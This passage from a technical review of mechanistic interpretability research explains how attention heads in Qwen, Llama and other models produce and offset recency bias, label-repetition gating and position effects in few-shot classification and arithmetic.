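Here $b$ is the recency bias and $s$ is the support for the correct label apart from that bias. If each case occurs equally often, the average margin is $s$. Heads that only opposed the latest label would change $b$ but not the average. Since the average rose, the brakes must also suppress the correct label in general.

For illustration, suppose the intact model has $s=0.7$ and $b=0$, and ablating the heads that cancel recency gives $s=2.1$ and $b=2.5$. The margin becomes 4.6 when the correct label comes last and −0.4 when it doesn't. The average margin triples, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

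Reordering the 12 demonstrations left Qwen's average margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The unchanged average is weak evidence that the model ignores order. If the demonstrations were already in random order, shuffling them would leave the correct label last about as often as before, so even a model with a strong recency bias would keep the same average. A better test, which compares prompts by the position of their last matching demonstration, with and without the brakes, showed that the brakes roughly cancelled the readers' preference at 12 demonstrations.

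The cancellation holds on average across prompts but not in every prompt, since a shift of more than a nat is larger than the average margin. Gao and Gao attribute these shifts to the readers' bias toward late labels, but they report no test that isolates the readers' contribution. Information passing between demonstrations may also contribute. Bakalova and colleagues found that earlier examples change how Gemma-2 represents later ones, so reordering could change the stored classes as well as the attention they receive.

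With six demonstrations, however, the heads that cancel recency outweighed those that cause it, giving the model a net push against the latest label. SmolLM3 showed the same change of direction between 6 and 12 demonstrations, and three of its heads accounted for most of the effect. When the two groups nearly cancel, a small difference in their strength determines whether a model leans toward late labels or away from them. This could help explain why Lu and colleagues found that the same label patterns did well in one model and badly in another, though Gao and Gao did not compare the same orders across models.

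Llama also has brakes, but each has little effect on its own. Ablating any one of the 288 heads in its upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Jointly ablating the 24 that ranked highest as brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

### What happens when researchers delete biased heads

Deleting every head whose ablation raises the average margin would remove the heads that cancel recency and leave a model that follows the last label. Deletion methods therefore need to measure the margin separately for each order, because an average over balanced prompts can improve while the bias gets worse.

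*UniBias* has some protection against this mistake. It chooses the set of components whose removal makes the average label logits most even, and removing the heads that oppose recency would usually make them less even. It also looks for heads that raise the label logits, so it would tend to miss heads that mainly lower them. But removing the heads that cause recency while leaving those that oppose it could overcorrect, if the opposing heads kept pushing against the latest label. Zhou and colleagues did not check how the remaining heads respond.

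*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in the smallest GPT-2 that belongs to the same broad family as the heads that cancel recency. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, where it improved the model's predictions.

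A suppressing head has no effect when there is nothing to suppress. Suppose a copying head adds 2 nats to a label and a suppressing head subtracts 1.2 in response. Ablating the copying head removes both effects, so the label loses only 0.8 nats, which understates the 2 nats the copying head added. McDougall and colleagues studied a task where the model chooses the right name to complete a sentence, and found that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after the main copying heads were ablated. If the heads that cancel recency respond in the same way to the heads that cause it, ablating the recency-causing heads one at a time would understate how strongly they push toward late labels.

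Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, took the opposite approach and removed components that promote copying. They gave models words paired with their vowel counts and looked for cases where the model wrongly repeated a count from the demonstrations. They traced these errors to individual neurons and set those neurons' weights to zero. Pruning 1–10% of the neurons in one layer improved results on a range of other tasks, such as changing verb tense.

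Those tasks usually call for a new answer, so copying one from a demonstration is usually wrong. In classification, the prompt normally contains the correct label too, and any wrong label the model chooses counts as a copying error under their definition. Removing copying neurons could then weaken both labels without correcting a preference for the label shown last. Ali and colleagues also tested film reviews but did not measure order sensitivity.

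### A signal that a label has repeated

The readers do little unless some label in the prompt has appeared at least twice. The following prompts show the contrast:

```
good film -> foo; dull plot -> bar; lovely cast -> foo; weak ending -> bar; great score ->
good film -> foo; dull plot -> bar; lovely cast -> vex; weak ending -> baz; great score ->
```

In the first prompt, labels recur and "foo" goes with praise. In the second, every label is new, so nothing suggests that the next label will repeat an earlier one. On prompts like the second, Qwen produced one of the labels only 10% of the time. It found the right label in about 20% of cases with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

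Gao and Gao traced this difference to a signal that the model computes in three steps:

1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label and mark the repetition.
2. In layers 20 to 23, other heads average these marks over all label positions and write the result at the end of the prompt.
3. The result changes the readers' query vectors, which lowers the score of the attention sink relative to the matching labels.

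In three strong readers, adding the signal to a prompt without repeated labels lowered the sink's relative score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. One of them put 91% of its attention on the sink when no label repeated and 21% when labels did. The signal therefore gates the lookup. It had a much smaller effect on the contrast between matching and non-matching labels.

The gate is probably not a major source of order sensitivity, because reordering the demonstrations doesn't change which labels repeat, and the second step averages over their positions. But it does affect how to interpret the main experiments of Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, which used prompts with one demonstration per class. If the same gate operates there, the readers would be mostly closed, and other routes to the answer would matter more than they do in longer prompts. Gao and Gao tested arbitrary labels, so familiar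 words such as "positive" and "negative" might behave differently.

To find out why a model would learn a gate, the researchers trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters on synthetic versions of the task. When looking up a label always gave the right answer, the models learned the lookup but no gate. In another version, prompts without repeated labels had an unpredictable answer. All four models that learned this version developed a gate. Their margins were 8.7 to 9.1 nats when labels repeated and 1.8 to 2.3 nats when they didn't. Training on ordinary text may favor a gate for the same reason, since most text contains no list of examples to copy from.

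The explanation of how the gate works is incomplete. In Qwen, only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passed through the query vectors of the twenty strongest readers. Llama's gate is much weaker, and the model gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats. Removing the heads that detect repetition changed the signal as predicted in all three models, but changed the answer as predicted only in Qwen.

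### Larger models, ordinary label words and failed predictions

Gao and Gao looked for the same parts in four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this time with ordinary words as labels. They ran each prompt twice, once with matching labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals, and once with the two labels swapped. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the margin was 5.40 nats with matching labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87 nats, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

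| Nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Word meaning held back by brakes | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Larger models were better at following exchanged labels, and their brakes held back more of the pull from word meaning. The last row sums the effects of heads that the researchers ablated one at a time. Results from four sizes of one model family can't show that the brakes cause the trend. The row also doesn't show that larger models resist recency better, because its heads were selected by their effect on the pull from word meaning, not from the latest label.

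Instruction tuning left much of this mechanism in place. It made both parts of Qwen3-4B's margin about 2.5 times larger but hardly changed their ratio. In the tuned model, 189 heads chosen in the base model still supplied 79% of the part that follows the demonstrations. Gao and Gao did not repeat the order experiment in the tuned model.

The detailed account covers a narrow task, with two classes, short sentences and at most 12 demonstrations. It doesn't cover long answers or written reasoning. No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This limit only partly explains why so many heads are involved, because amplifying a few readers did not fully make up for removing the others. When Gao and Gao removed 17 readers and quadrupled the output of the remaining three, about half of the lost margin came back with the labels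 "zorp" and "quil", and almost none with "foo" and "bar".

They had also predicted that training on long prompts would strengthen the brakes, because recency bias should do more harm there. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats in a model trained on long prompts and by 1.44 in one trained on short prompts. Both figures are close to the original 1.39, so brief training on many demonstrations evidently doesn't change the brakes, though longer or different training might. The readers became about three times as important in both models. How the brakes arise in pretraining remains unknown.

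### Later demonstrations that offset earlier ones

Demonstrations may also balance one another before the model reaches the query. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five pairs of numbers that differed by a constant. The model should infer from 3 → 10 and 21 → 28, for example, that it must add 7. Replacing the outputs of three heads with their averages cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to three other important heads usually made almost no difference.

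Each of the three heads collects its information mainly from the answer tokens, as the anchor hypothesis suggests. At the answer "10", the signal is for 7, the difference between the answer and the input. When the pairs in a prompt had different constants, each answer still supplied the constant of its own pair. The head then adds up these signals, with more weight on answers that receive more attention.

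Hu and colleagues measured the strength of the correct signal at each of the five answers and calculated how each of the ten pairs of strengths correlated across 100 prompts. In the strongest head, the negative correlations summed to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27, averaged over 30 constants. When the signal from one demonstration was weak, the signal from another thus tended to be stronger. They call this self-correction, meaning that later demonstrations suppress mistakes from earlier ones.

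A correlation alone doesn't show which answer influences the other, but if the number pairs are independent, the causal mask means that only the earlier answer can influence the later one. The net correlation of −1.74 is substantial, because the correlations among five quantities can't sum to less than −2.5. However, the measurement tracks only how strongly each answer signals the correct constant, so it doesn't show that later demonstrations oppose a particular wrong constant. Hu and colleagues also didn't intervene on an earlier signal to see whether later ones would respond.

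Gradient descent on one example at a time would produce a similar pattern. Suppose two demonstrations both have input 1 and target 1, and the step size is 0.5. If the first raises the weight from 0 to 0.5, the second adds 0.25. If the first instead raises it too far, to 0.8, the second adds only 0.1. A later demonstration contributes less when earlier ones have moved the weight closer to the target. A model that merely avoided adding redundant information would behave the same way.

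Self-correction makes each demonstration's contribution depend more on the demonstrations before it, but it could still make the total less dependent on order. Hu and colleagues did not test this by reordering the pairs. Self-correction was less consistent outside the Llama models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three heads showed clear negative correlations, another was mixed, and in the third the positive correlations were much larger.

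### When one demonstration is wrong

Self-correction evidently has limits, because a single bad example can mislead a model. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, replaced one correct demonstration with one that followed a different rule. One task was to work out whether a question mark stood for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the other was to learn the meanings of invented words. They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with up to eight demonstrations.

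The bad demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The size of the drop depended on the bad demonstration's position, although every demonstration gave the same amount of evidence about the rule. In the arithmetic task, when the bad demonstration changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the bad demonstration's rule in 81% of cases. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so reasoning doesn't remove every effect of position, at least when the demonstrations conflict.

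To find heads that give certain positions too much influence, Jiao and colleagues multiplied two quantities for each head and position $p$:

$$V^{(p)}=A^{(p)}\cdot\frac{\lVert o_{\text{bad}}^{(p)}-o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

$A^{(p)}$ is the head's average attention from the end of the query to the tokens of demonstration $p$. The fraction measures how much the head's output changes when that demonstration is wrong. Heads with high scores, called vulnerability heads, were mostly in the early and middle layers. A second group, called susceptible heads, were mostly in late layers. These heads supported the correct rule over the wrong one much less when the wrong demonstration was present.

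Jiao and colleagues then ablated heads of each kind in the arithmetic task. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on prompts with a bad demonstration after they removed eight heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

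The gains over random heads support a causal role for both groups, but they are modest in most models. Ablating 5 to 10 vulnerability heads also reduced the variance between positions by 12–22.5%. That lowers the standard deviation by only 6–12%, so most of the position effect must come from elsewhere. Jiao and colleagues give no comparison with random heads for this measure.

Like the readers, the vulnerability heads give some positions more influence than others. The brakes write against the latest label whether it is right or wrong, so they could limit the harm when the last label is wrong but make matters worse when it is correct. Both studies examined versions of Qwen3-4B, but neither checked whether its groups of heads overlap with the other's.
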